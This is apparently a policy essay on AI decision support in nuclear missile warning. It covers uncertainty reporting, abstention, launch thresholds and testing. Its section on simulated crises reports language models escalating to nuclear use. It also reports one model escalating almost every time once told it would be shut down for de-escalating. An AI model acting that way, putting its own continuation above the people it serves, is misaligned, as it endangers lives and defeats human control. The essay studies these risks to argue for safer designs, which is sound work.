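All four studies also tested people one at a time, whereas officers assess warnings in conferences. If three officers each had a 31 per cent chance of accepting a false warning and judged it independently, all three would accept it only 3 per cent of the time. But officers who see the same AI verdict do not judge independently, and a junior officer may hesitate to contradict both the machine and a general. On the other hand, a single doubter with access to the raw data might be enough to stop the rest from accepting the warning.

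Errors of omission are the largest gap in the evidence. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could detect only errors of commission. Tao's final crisis and the Israeli strike decisions also tested whether people would act on a machine's advice. Yet when a solar burst blinds a radar, the likely problem is an empty screen. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for equally harmful action. An officer might therefore resist an AI that calls for a strike but accept without question its report that there is nothing to see.

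## How should the system express its uncertainty?

An officer can question an AI's report that no missiles are in flight only if the display also shows which sensors could have detected one. A single confidence score omits this because it merges four separate pieces of information: how probable an attack is, how good the evidence is, which sensors could detect a missile, and what observation would confirm or rule out an attack and when it would be available.

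In the illustrative numbers used earlier, the probability of attack is about 1 per cent both after one infrared alarm in calm times with the radar blind and after two alarms in a severe crisis during a bad solar storm. An officer who saw only "1 per cent" couldn't tell these situations apart, although they call for different next steps. In the first, getting the radar working again would nearly settle whether an attack is under way. In the second, an alarm from another sensor exposed to the storm would barely change the probability, so the officer needs one that the storm can't affect.

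### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies already try to keep likelihood and confidence separate. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees those agencies, uses "likelihood" for the chance that an event will happen and "confidence" for how well founded the analyst's judgement is. Confidence depends partly on the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence.

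That ban was a response to confusion. A National Intelligence University paper (NIU, 2024), which uses information up to April 2019, recounts that senior readers complained about assessments that mixed the two. In 2013 a top official ordered analysts to separate them, and the 2015 directive made this a general rule. The confusion continued because the directive didn't define high, moderate or low confidence. Agencies used different criteria and seemed to default to "moderate" in most products.

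NIU also shows that likelihood and confidence can't be fully separated. An analyst can sensibly write that one country will probably invade another and express moderate confidence in that judgement, but it makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain with low confidence, because weak evidence doesn't justify near-certainty.

Software can avoid some of this trouble by defining confidence, for example by how far the probability would move if a doubtful assumption were wrong. In the earlier two-sensor example, the 9 per cent probability of attack after two alarms had low confidence, because a different guess about shared failures could move it to 3 or 99 per cent. During the severe storm, the probability never rose above 1 per cent. The conclusion that the alarms don't establish an attack is therefore firmer during the storm, even though the sensors are in worse condition.

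The directive also requires analysts to state the assumptions their argument depends on and explain what follows if those assumptions are wrong. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would change the judgement. For missile warning, this would mean naming the next independent sensor reading and when it is due.

The directive's likelihood scale is less useful here because its seven bands run only from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). If the probability of an attack rises from 0.01 to 1 per cent, it has increased a hundredfold but only just reached the lowest band. A warning system would do better to give odds such as "1 in 10,000".

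### What "high confidence" means in missile warning

NORAD's traditional test for high confidence is whether more than one type of sensor supports the warning. This test doesn't account for the possibility that a single cause could affect all the sensors. Infrared and radar alarms during a solar storm would pass this test even if the probability of attack were 0.01 per cent.

Warning crews have also used "confidence" more narrowly, to mean confidence that their own report was valid. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) describes operators passing on this kind of confidence from the Pave Paws radars, which were used to detect submarine-launched missiles. An operator could rightly be confident that a radar had tracked something while NORAD had little confidence that it was an attack. If an AI combined the two into one score, the people receiving it couldn't tell whether a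 low score meant doubt about the radar report or doubt that there was an attack.

Officially, warning must be "unambiguous". Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) concedes that infrared satellites "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning", which is the usual argument for a second sensor type. Hayes objects to how often STRATCOM's 2011 instruction repeats the word, because real information is normally degraded, and calls designing a system around it "likely often misleading if not delusional". The word could be read more charitably as a standard that reports must meet before anyone treats them as warning. Even then, reports that fall short need a label, or developers will be tempted to hide the doubt.

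The rules for theatre warning, which covers shorter-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, include some of the better practices. If a loss of capability lasts, or will probably last, more than two minutes, crews must immediately report the outage, its cause and when they expect to recover. That is nearly all an officer needs to know about a blind sensor. But two minutes is a long time when a missile from a nearby submarine takes 12 minutes to arrive. The status rating also loses information, because each unit rates its sensors, processors and communications but reports only the worst of the three. A red rating could therefore mean a blind sensor or a broken data link.

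The same rules cover voice conferences. If a command post doesn't answer a roll call, the crew announces "Nothing Heard" and keeps trying to reach it on another line. The crew doesn't take silence for agreement. A display could treat a silent radar the same way.

NORAD made a similar change to its line-test messages after the false alarms of June 1980. Hart and Goldwater write that the new messages report only the condition of the communications system, whereas the old ones also reported zero missiles.

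### Words or numbers?

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

A standard vocabulary helps only if readers know and apply it. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, surveyed people in 24 countries about the UN climate panel's probability terms. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term reduced the error. Missile warning is a very different setting from climate reporting, but if officers also read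 "very unlikely" as closer to even odds, a reassuring message will sound alarming.

The usual objection to numbers is false precision, and critics have raised it against confidence levels too. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency piloted a compromise that gave a percentage for the probability and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources. The agency dropped it, though some later products still gave percentages or chances out of ten. For a warning system, rounded odds with a range seem best. Rounding to "about 1 in 10,000" avoids the false precision of "0.0098 per cent".

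### Experiments with confidence displays

The most relevant experiment found that people make better use of a machine when they can see its confidence change. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw continually updated information on the aid's confidence in its current performance.

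The pilots who received updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. An aid's overall reliability is a poor guide to its accuracy in any particular case, and the updates helped pilots decide when to rely on the aid.

With 15 pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The pilots could also see whether their response was working and change it, but a missile warning officer may get no such feedback, and a missile launch can't be reversed. The display would help only if the aid's confidence fell when its accuracy did. The aid's confidence can stay high in a solar storm unlike anything in its training data, and a continually updated display would then keep misleading officers.

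Sensor health should appear separately from the model's confidence. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a reactor display designed along these lines. The display shows the leading diagnosis of a fault and lets operators call up the alternatives, each with a confidence level. It can also show the reasons for the diagnosis, whether faulty instruments may be producing the symptoms, and how much time remains before the reactor shuts down automatically.

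Cho and Lee don't report a trial of this design with operators. The leading diagnosis is always visible, but operators have to request the alternatives, the detailed instrument checks and the time remaining, which are some of the most useful information. This keeps the screen uncluttered, and a reactor crew may well have time to ask. A missile-warning crew may not, so its first screen should show which sensors are blind and when the next check is due.

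People may also trust a clear display more than they should. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop in which analysts, former military advisers and others worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI tools. Participants worried that leaders would treat an AI's likelihood estimates as objective truth, especially when the estimates matched what they already believed. They also thought that graphs and sliders made outputs seem credible even though nobody could see the logic behind them. Some feared that a low predicted chance of conflict would encourage leaders to take more risks.

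These opinions come from a single workshop and don't measure how leaders behave. But they point to a weakness in any display of uncertainty, since a well-drawn range can make a guess look like a measurement. Few groups imagined users asking about a model's assumptions or missing data. A display could show the main assumption next to the number, so that users see it without having to ask.

### When a language model writes the report

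Language models are more likely to be used in this process to write briefings than to serve as sensors. They could summarize tracks and intelligence in a short briefing, and their wording might then determine how certain an officer feels.

A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models asked to give their confidence as a percentage tended to be overconfident, mostly giving figures between 80 and 100 per cent. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read models' answers with explanations overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

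The models' internal probabilities were a better guide than their prose. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match those probabilities, readers' estimates became more accurate. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the error rates are out of date, but developers can still use the same method of comparing what a model calculates, what it writes and what a reader concludes.

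Summaries can also omit the source's caveats. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than those in the originals, even when told to be accurate. Their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. In a warning centre, the equivalent would be turning "the satellite reported a possible launch during a particle storm" into "the satellite detected a launch".

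The software check that NORAD added to its messages after June 1980 can detect a corrupted digit, but not a paraphrase that changes a message's meaning. It would be safer to put the likelihood, a list of the blind sensors and the next check in fixed fields that the language model can't edit. The model could still write the explanation underneath.

### When the system should decline to answer

Abstention means declining to give an assessment because the inputs don't support one. The standard way to set the threshold is to compare the cost of declining with the cost of being wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that declining costs 1 unit in delay and extra work, a false report of attack costs 100, and a false report of no attack costs 1,000. If the probability of attack is p, the expected costs are:

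reporting "attack": (1 − p) × 100

reporting "no attack": p × 1,000

The first is below 1 only when p is above 99 per cent, and the second only when p is below 0.1 per cent. The system should decline when p is between these values. A 9 per cent probability of attack after two alarms would fall in this range, as would a 1 per cent probability after a single alarm. Higher penalties for errors would widen the range.

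This rule has a serious flaw in missile warning. If every sensor went blind for a harmless reason, the probability of attack would stay at its base rate of one in a million, and the system would reassure officers by reporting "no attack" only because attacks are rare. The rule therefore needs a second condition: the system may report "no attack" only if its working sensors would probably have detected one. The system needs to apply this condition to each region separately, since the sensors may cover one and miss another.

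Abstention can also cause far more missed warnings than its frequency suggests. In an earlier example, the radar went blind for no known reason in one hour out of 1,000, but half of all attackers would blind it first. A system that abstained whenever this happened would give no assessment for only about nine hours a year in peacetime, but also during half of all real attacks. The system must therefore say why it is abstaining. An officer should be much more worried by "cannot assess: radar blind, cause unknown" than by "cannot assess: radar blinded by a confirmed solar burst".

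Crews would probably learn to ignore frequent abstentions. With the same numbers, there would be about 2,000 harmless abstentions for each one caused by an attack, and crews would learn to ignore them faster if the system abstained ten times as often. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater described a similar difficulty with the satellites, which had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without sending officers too many irrelevant reports. They called that balance "a continuing problem".

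A system that declines to give an assessment can limit the harm by withholding as little as possible. It could decline to combine the sensors' reports but still pass on each one, or decline to assess only one region. The officers' procedure also needs to include "cannot assess" as an option. In the 1980 procedure, NORAD's commander ended the first stage of an alert by judging that the data showed either the presence or the absence of a threat. If an AI reports "cannot assess" to people who must choose between those two, it may only leave them to guess.

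Developers would also have to reward abstention in testing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models guess partly because most tests give zero for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. It proposes telling the model a confidence threshold and setting the penalty for errors to match. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a right answer would score 1 point, a wrong one would lose 9, and declining would score zero, so guessing would raise the expected score only if the answer had more than a 90 per cent chance of being right. A warning system would also need different penalties for false alarms and missed attacks.

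### One alarm, two messages

Suppose that a satellite reports several launches at 14:02 and Radar A reports incoming objects at 14:06. Charged particles from an earlier solar eruption are hitting the satellite, and a radio burst from a new one is reaching Radar A. A program that treated the two as independent would send this:

> MISSILE ATTACK. Confidence 99%. Confirmed by infrared and radar.

The calculation behind the message is correct except for one assumption, which the message doesn't show. A better report would use the same sensor data differently, with figures from the severe-storm example, in which the Sun has a 1 per cent chance of triggering both alarms within the hour.

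| Field | Message at 14:06 |
|---|---|
| Assessment | Attack not confirmed. Independent check due by 14:10. |
| Likelihood of attack | About 1 in 10,000 in calm times; about 1 in 100 in a severe crisis. |
| Evidence | Weak. Satellite and Radar A both report missiles, but solar activity could have caused both reports. |
| Cannot see | Radar B, swamped by solar noise since 13:58. Its silence is not evidence against an attack. |
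| Next independent check | Radar C, on the night side and out of the burst's reach. Passed a health check at 14:05. Should detect any real missiles by 14:10. |
| If Radar C detects missiles | Likelihood rises to about 50% in calm times and 99% in a severe crisis. |
| If Radar C detects nothing | Likelihood returns to its level before the alarms. |
| Earliest impact if real | 14:30 |

The report gives two likelihoods because officers can judge the political situation well enough to choose between them, and software can't. Showing both figures also lets officers see how much depends on that choice. The two rows on Radar C's result commit everyone to an interpretation before the result arrives, which makes an unwelcome answer harder to explain away.

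The report could still be wrong. If Radar C shared a computer with Radar A, the same fault could appear on both, so Radar C would not be an independent check. The estimate of the storm's effect might also be too high, and the report would then understate the chance of a real attack for four minutes. The report should therefore show what it relies on, so that an officer who knows of a shared computer or a mistaken solar reading can object.

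### Do leaders need one clear answer?

In a well-known story recounted by the National Security Archive, a false alarm woke national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, who believed the President would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Nobody could study a table of likelihoods in that time. Participants in the European workshop also observed that confident speakers often influenced decisions more than data did, so a general who sounds sure might sway a decision more than a carefully hedged report.

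The system's report should open with a short line, but that line doesn't have to be a fused score. "Attack not confirmed, independent check due by 14:10" is as brief as "Missile attack, 99 per cent", and it gives a leader something definite. The rest of the report is for the officers who have to answer the leader's questions. Brzezinski's case supports reporting the check instead of a score, because two missile counts only made him more certain of an attack, and news from the other warning systems ended the alarm.

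An ICBM attack leaves enough time to wait for a check. By the mid-1980s estimates, waiting for a slow radar confirmation would have left a president about 17 minutes to decide instead of about 20. In the mock message, Radar C's result would arrive 20 minutes before impact.

Missiles from a nearby submarine are a much harder case, because the second sensor's report might come too late for a decision. No wording can solve that problem, and telling a leader to expect a check that can't arrive in time would do harm. When no check can arrive in time, the first line should read "Attack not confirmed. No independent check possible before impact." A leader might find that unbearable to read, but a 99 per cent score would hide the same lack of confirmation.

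## What should the system recommend when it cannot see?

Even when an AI accurately reports "no independent check possible before impact", a leader still has to decide what to do. The system could stop there, suggest protective steps, or recommend a launch. Recommending a launch is very hard to defend when the sensors have failed, because it requires a higher probability of attack than the remaining evidence can usually support. Protective steps require much less evidence, though some could frighten the other side into attacking.

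### How sure would a leader have to be?

A leader can launch on warning, relying on sensor reports alone, or wait for a better report or the first explosions. Call the probability of a real attack p. Let L_false be the loss from launching when there is no attack, which means starting a nuclear war by mistake. Let L_wait be the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real. The expected losses are:

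launching now: (1 − p) × L_false

waiting: p × L_wait

Launching has the lower expected loss only if:

p > L_false ÷ (L_false + L_wait)

If a mistaken launch would be ten times as bad as waiting during a real attack, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent. In the earlier two-sensor example, a program that treated the alarms as independent would calculate a 99 per cent probability and recommend a launch. The corrected probability of 9 per cent is far below the threshold.

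| Loss from a mistaken launch, compared with the loss from waiting | Probability of attack needed to justify a launch |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as large | 9.1% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 91% |
| 100 times as large | 99.01% |
| 1,000 times as large | 99.9% |

The 99 per cent figure is 98.99 before rounding, so even that would fall just short of the threshold if a mistaken launch were 100 times as bad as waiting during a real attack. A launch at 9 per cent would be justified only if waiting during a real attack were more than ten times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

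L_wait is also smaller than it first appears. Launching doesn't stop the warheads already on their way, so the people they kill die in either case. L_wait includes only what a prompt launch would save. That could include missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, the ability to retaliate at all if the leadership is about to die, and the lives that a quick strike might save by destroying enemy weapons not yet fired.

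The ratio between the two losses depends on how a leader weighs foreign lives against domestic ones and on how much retaliation is worth once deterrence has failed, so no sensor can measure it. A developer who builds a ratio into the software makes part of the leader's decision in advance.

### What a few more minutes are worth

The rule's biggest omission is the possibility that the leader will learn more. Another sensor report may be minutes away, and waiting for it can be the better choice even when p is above the threshold.

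Suppose p is 99 per cent, L_false is 10 and L_wait is 1. Launching now has an expected loss of 0.1. Suppose also that an independent radar will report in four minutes, and that it detects 99 per cent of real attacks and almost never gives a false alarm. If the leader waits and launches only if this radar detects missiles, the expected loss falls by a factor of ten, to about 0.01, nearly all of it from the chance that the radar misses a real attack. Waiting is therefore better, even though p is well above the 91 per cent threshold.

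That assumes the delay causes no loss. If some missiles would be destroyed in those four minutes, waiting would still be better as long as the loss from the delay was less than about 9 per cent of L_wait. In the earlier mock message, with impact at 14:30, a launch that takes six minutes could start as late as 14:24, so the leader could wait for Radar C's report at 14:10 without any such loss.

If the check would come after the last moment to launch, as it might with missiles from a nearby submarine, it has no value for the launch decision, so the simple rule applies again.

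The rule also needs a single value of p, but in the earlier example p could be anywhere from 3 to 99 per cent, depending on how often the sensors fail together. Suppose that before the alarms an officer thought the two extremes, no shared false alarms and three in ten shared, were equally likely. After a double alarm, p should be about 6 per cent rather than the average of 51 per cent. Shared failures make a double alarm much more common, so a double alarm is evidence of shared failures.

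### Protective steps that look like preparation for war

An escalatory recommendation is advice to take a step that raises the risk of war or that an adversary could read as preparation for attack. Launching is the extreme case, but even an easily reversed step can be escalatory.

| Response | How easily leaders can reverse it | How an adversary might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Check the sensors and outside data | Nothing to reverse | Probably not at all |
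| Call the other government | Easily, though the call reveals doubt | As a question, or as an accusation |
| Move leaders to safety | Within hours | As preparation for a first strike |
| Start bomber engines | Within minutes | As preparation for an attack |
| Send bombers into the air | Only while radio recall works | As the possible start of an attack |
| Launch missiles | Impossible | As an attack |

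The order isn't exact. Starting engines is quicker to reverse than moving a government, but satellites may detect it sooner. Reversibility can also change with conditions. In May 1967, for example, the solar eruption would have made American bombers hard to recall. Software that ranks responses should therefore check whether the means of reversing each one still works.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental escalation, where a state does something it didn't intend, from inadvertent escalation, where it acts deliberately but doesn't know that it has crossed an adversary's red line. Protective steps mostly risk inadvertent escalation. A leader who approves a list of sensible precautions could bring the world close to war without knowing it, much as Brezhnev feared in 1979.

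The same threshold rule works for these lesser steps, with different losses. Suppose that moving leaders to safety causes a loss of 1 unit if the alarm is false, and failing to move them causes a loss of 200 units if it is real. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 201, or 0.5 per cent, so a 9 per cent probability of attack easily justifies the move. In a crisis, however, the other side might take the move as a sign of a coming strike. If that risk raises the loss from a false alarm to 20 units, the threshold rises to 9 per cent and the decision is close.

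The danger is greater if the other side's sensors are unreliable too. If one country starts its bombers' engines, the other may raise its estimate of the base rate of attack. In the earlier example, a hundredfold rise would lift the probability of attack after two false alarms from 9 to 91 per cent, which is at the threshold for launching.

Calling the other government seems the most useful of the early steps, because it can bring in information that the sensors can't. A government that has just launched a research rocket can say so. But an attacker would lie, and the question might reveal that the caller's radars aren't working. The answer is therefore most useful when the caller can check it, for instance against a launch site or trajectory that the other side names.

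### How language models behave in simulated crises

A language model that writes a leader's briefing may also suggest what to do. Researchers have tested what models recommend in wargames, simulated crises in which players make a country's decisions. The published games show what can change a model's advice, but they don't involve failed sensors, so they can't show how a model would handle a missing radar.

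*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. In each run, one model played eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days, and each country chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The study scored posturing at 4 points and nuclear attacks at 60, so even a show of force counted as escalation.

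None of the models showed a significant fall in escalation, and their escalation scores sometimes rose by more than half in one turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2 per cent of its actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in 7 per cent. The researchers had given some countries conflicting goals from the start, which may explain part of the escalation.

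In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had three OpenAI models simulate teams facing the same crisis. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices.

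The President's priorities in the game were to protect American service members, protect the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. When the researchers added these priorities to GPT-3.5's briefing, it fired on Chinese vessels more often. Instructing a warning system to avoid escalation may therefore do little if another goal ranks higher.

Developers have replaced all of those models. A more elaborate study, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

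In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those meant for military targets in the disputed area. Individual models used them in 64 to 86 per cent of their games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when random accidents in the game escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

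GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. That should worry anyone who plans to ask a language model for advice ten minutes before an apparent impact. But Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

The rules also favoured escalation. Whichever side chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright, so a model that escalated was partly playing the game well. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a crisis with no set goals and let the models write their own moves. The two sides found ways to avoid war, even after one received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis became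 a nuclear war.

League and Dawson suggest that the objective drives escalation more than the model does, but concede that they ran each version too few times to settle the question. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on training data, which contain far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down.

Two larger studies suggest that objectives do matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models play a game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent couldn't hit back. Touchent told the models that their leadership expected them to win, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. Four models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs under every condition, including when they were already winning easily.

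In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked eight models policy questions with no game to win. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the contrast fits League and Dawson's explanation better than one based on training data alone.

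Both studies also found that details irrelevant to the danger could change the advice. With an easy win already secured, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to reason entirely in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent.

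Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked such a model twice could get two very different recommendations from the same evidence.

The models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of that gap may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. There is also no human baseline, and experts might disagree with one another just as often.

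*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which five newer models were asked to manage a minor naval incident. All five chose to de-escalate. Fitoussi then added that parliament would shut the AI down for good if it de-escalated again. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, while the other four models almost always continued to de-escalate. One blogger's test of a contrived situation is weak evidence of how Grok would behave in a command centre, but it is still a good reason to keep information about the software's own future out of its inputs.

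Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models had no option to ask for more information. For missile warning, this is the most important gap, because asking is usually the best response to a blind sensor. When the researchers allowed "none of the above" on a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. A fixed list of options may therefore make a model look more decisive than it otherwise would.

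Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames can expose a model's failures but can't show that it is safe to use. That seems right. Payne's 95 per cent isn't a forecast of what a fielded system would recommend, and the low rates of nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study don't show that any model is safe to use in strategic warning.

### Status, options or any action?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have declared in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These declarations don't settle what software may recommend, because a person could keep the final decision under any of the three positions below.

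The most cautious position is that the AI should only report status. It would give the likelihood of attack, list the sensors that can't see and name the next check. People would then decide what to do, which keeps the value judgement out of the software. It also prevents people from following a wrong recommendation, as some did in Tao's experiment.

But a status report such as "Attack, 99 per cent" is in effect a recommendation, even if no explicit one follows. Officers also need options quickly, and today's command-centre software already presents them. According to a Lawfare podcast, advocates of AI want it to give leaders a list of possible actions because nobody can decide well in the time available without preparation. The podcast counters that in past false alarms, people stepped back when automated systems had failed. That is a good argument for keeping people in charge, but those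 people would still have benefited from a list of things to check.

A middle position would let the AI offer options, with the reversible ones first. For the mock message, the list at 14:06 might look like this:

1. Wait for Radar C, due by 14:10. This leaves every other option open.
2. Ask the other government about the reported launches.
3. Prepare to move leaders to safety. The other side may notice.

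The system should show how long each option will remain available, so that a leader can see what would be lost by waiting. Its list would not include a launch. The President would still hear the choices for retaliation from the head of STRATCOM, but the software wouldn't recommend any of them.

Listing reversible steps first will influence people, because they tend to start at the top of a list. It could also waste time if the first step can't produce an answer before impact, so the software should drop any check whose result would arrive too late. Officials can work out most of the list in peacetime, when they have time to argue about it. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests a similar role for advanced AI, helping leaders explore beforehand how crises might run out of control.

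The least restrictive position would let the AI recommend any action, including a launch. The best argument for it is that software may become a better judge than the officers it advises, in which case forbidding its advice could lead to more deaths. AI is improving quickly enough to make this argument worth taking seriously.

One answer is that leaders would get most of the benefit anyway, because better judgement of the evidence would make the probability of attack in the status report more accurate. The software would also need a ratio of losses to turn that probability into a recommendation to launch, and better sensor analysis can't supply one. The other answer is that nobody could confirm the improvement. Testers would need dozens of warnings with known outcomes, some of them real nuclear attacks, to tell whether a system's warnings are right 99 per cent of the time or 90 per cent.

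The middle position therefore looks best, with the system recommending less as more sensors fail. While independent sensors are working, the software could suggest precautions that an adversary might notice, along with a warning about how they would look. If it can't rule out a shared cause for the alarms, it should put the checks first and describe the visible precautions without recommending them. If it has no working sensors, it should report that and suggest only ways to get information again.

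### What waiting could cost

Waiting may do harm in a real attack, which makes restraint harder to defend. Missiles in silos are fixed targets, and an attacker would aim at them first. A leader who waits for certainty could lose most of them before giving an order.

The usual reply is that submarines at sea would survive. Horowitz and colleagues write that a country's ability to strike back depends largely on how hard it is for an enemy to find and track its mobile missiles and submarines. A few American submarines carry hundreds of warheads, so the United States could still retaliate after losing every silo. It would lose some choice of targets and perhaps the chance to destroy enemy missiles not yet fired, a real loss but far smaller than losing the whole deterrent.

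This reply is weaker for countries that have few submarines or keep them mostly in port. It could also weaken over time. Horowitz and colleagues note that machine learning might help find hidden launchers, though a disarming strike would need to locate and track nearly all of them at once. They also argue that the countries most worried about losing the ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation. The governments under most pressure to launch early would then also be the most tempted to let software recommend doing so.

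An attack on the leadership is harder to answer. A missile from a nearby submarine could kill the President before anyone confirmed the warning, and the country's own surviving submarines are little use if nobody with authority can order them to fire. It helps to move leaders to safety, keep successors in different places and have command aircraft already in the air. A leader could also give a conditional order to retaliate, which would take effect only if nuclear explosions on home soil confirmed the attack.

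A conditional order removes much of the reason to launch on an unconfirmed alarm, because killing the leader would no longer prevent retaliation. But it moves the problem to another set of sensors. Someone would have to be sure that the explosions were real, and not mistake a communications failure during a solar storm for the death of the government. The order might still be less risky, since a nuclear explosion leaves far more evidence than a missile track.

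The most troubling objection to a cautious system is that an enemy could exploit it. If an adversary learns that the software advises waiting whenever its sensors fail, the obvious way to begin an attack is to disable them. There is a rough parallel in Payne's games, where GPT-5.2 consistently announced restraint and followed through when there were no deadlines. The other two models learned that they could escalate safely, and GPT-5.2 lost every such game against them.

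The parallel is limited because GPT-5.2 lost by yielding turn after turn, whereas a leader who waits four minutes for a radar can still retaliate. Threats also worked poorly in those games, where opponents backed down only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action. An attacker who blinds the radars can destroy some missiles on the ground but is still exposed to the submarines.

The software can also treat an outage as stronger evidence of attack as attackers change their methods. If knowing about a cautious rule led 90 per cent of attackers to blind the radar first, rather than the 50 per cent assumed earlier, an unexplained outage in a crisis would raise the probability of attack to 47 per cent instead of 33. That is still far below the threshold for launching, but well above the one for moving leaders to safety. The software can therefore remain cautious about irreversible steps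 and still recommend moving leaders after an outage.

A clever attacker would instead try to make the outage look natural. With the same crisis figures, a report of a solar burst strong enough to blind the radar cuts the probability of attack from 33 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. A forged solar reading could therefore help the attacker more than the jamming. The software should accept the solar explanation only when several observatories report the burst over separate links, at least one of them outside the military network that carries the radar data.

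## How could this behaviour be tested and required?

A warning system might run for decades without encountering a solar burst and an apparent attack in the same hour, so engineers can find out how it would behave only by staging the two together. No government has published such a test programme for missile warning, so the tests described here are a proposal. The existing rules are public, and most of them govern who may decide to use nuclear weapons. Almost none govern the quality of the information that person receives.

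### Staging the failures

Testers could begin by replaying past false alarms. Much of the original data is lost or secret, so they would have to reconstruct the sensor readings from written accounts and feed them to a copy of the software. In a replay of June 1980, they would leave the sensor data unchanged and corrupt the AI's message after it was sent, because the original fault corrupted outgoing messages. In a replay of November 1979, they would put a simulated attack into the AI's inputs, and the AI could pass only by noticing that data arriving by another route showed no launches.

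Developers know how past false alarms ended, and a model may have learned from accounts of them, so testers should change the details. They should also pair each false alarm with a real attack that looks the same at first, because otherwise software that dismissed every alarm would get a perfect score. In the attack paired with the 1995 Norwegian rocket, the first few minutes would look the same, but the missile would then keep flying towards Russia.

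Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a system's data or equipment to see how it responds. Testers would need to corrupt many sensors at once, because breaking them one at a time would miss the failures that matter here. They could add solar noise to every radar on the sunlit side of the Earth, scatter particle hits across every satellite's images, or send the wrong time to all the ground stations. They should corrupt the raw signals, since corrupting finished tracks would skip the software that produces them. Partial faults are also worth including, because a half-working radar is harder to recognise as faulty than a dead one. The tests should run on computers with no connection to live displays.

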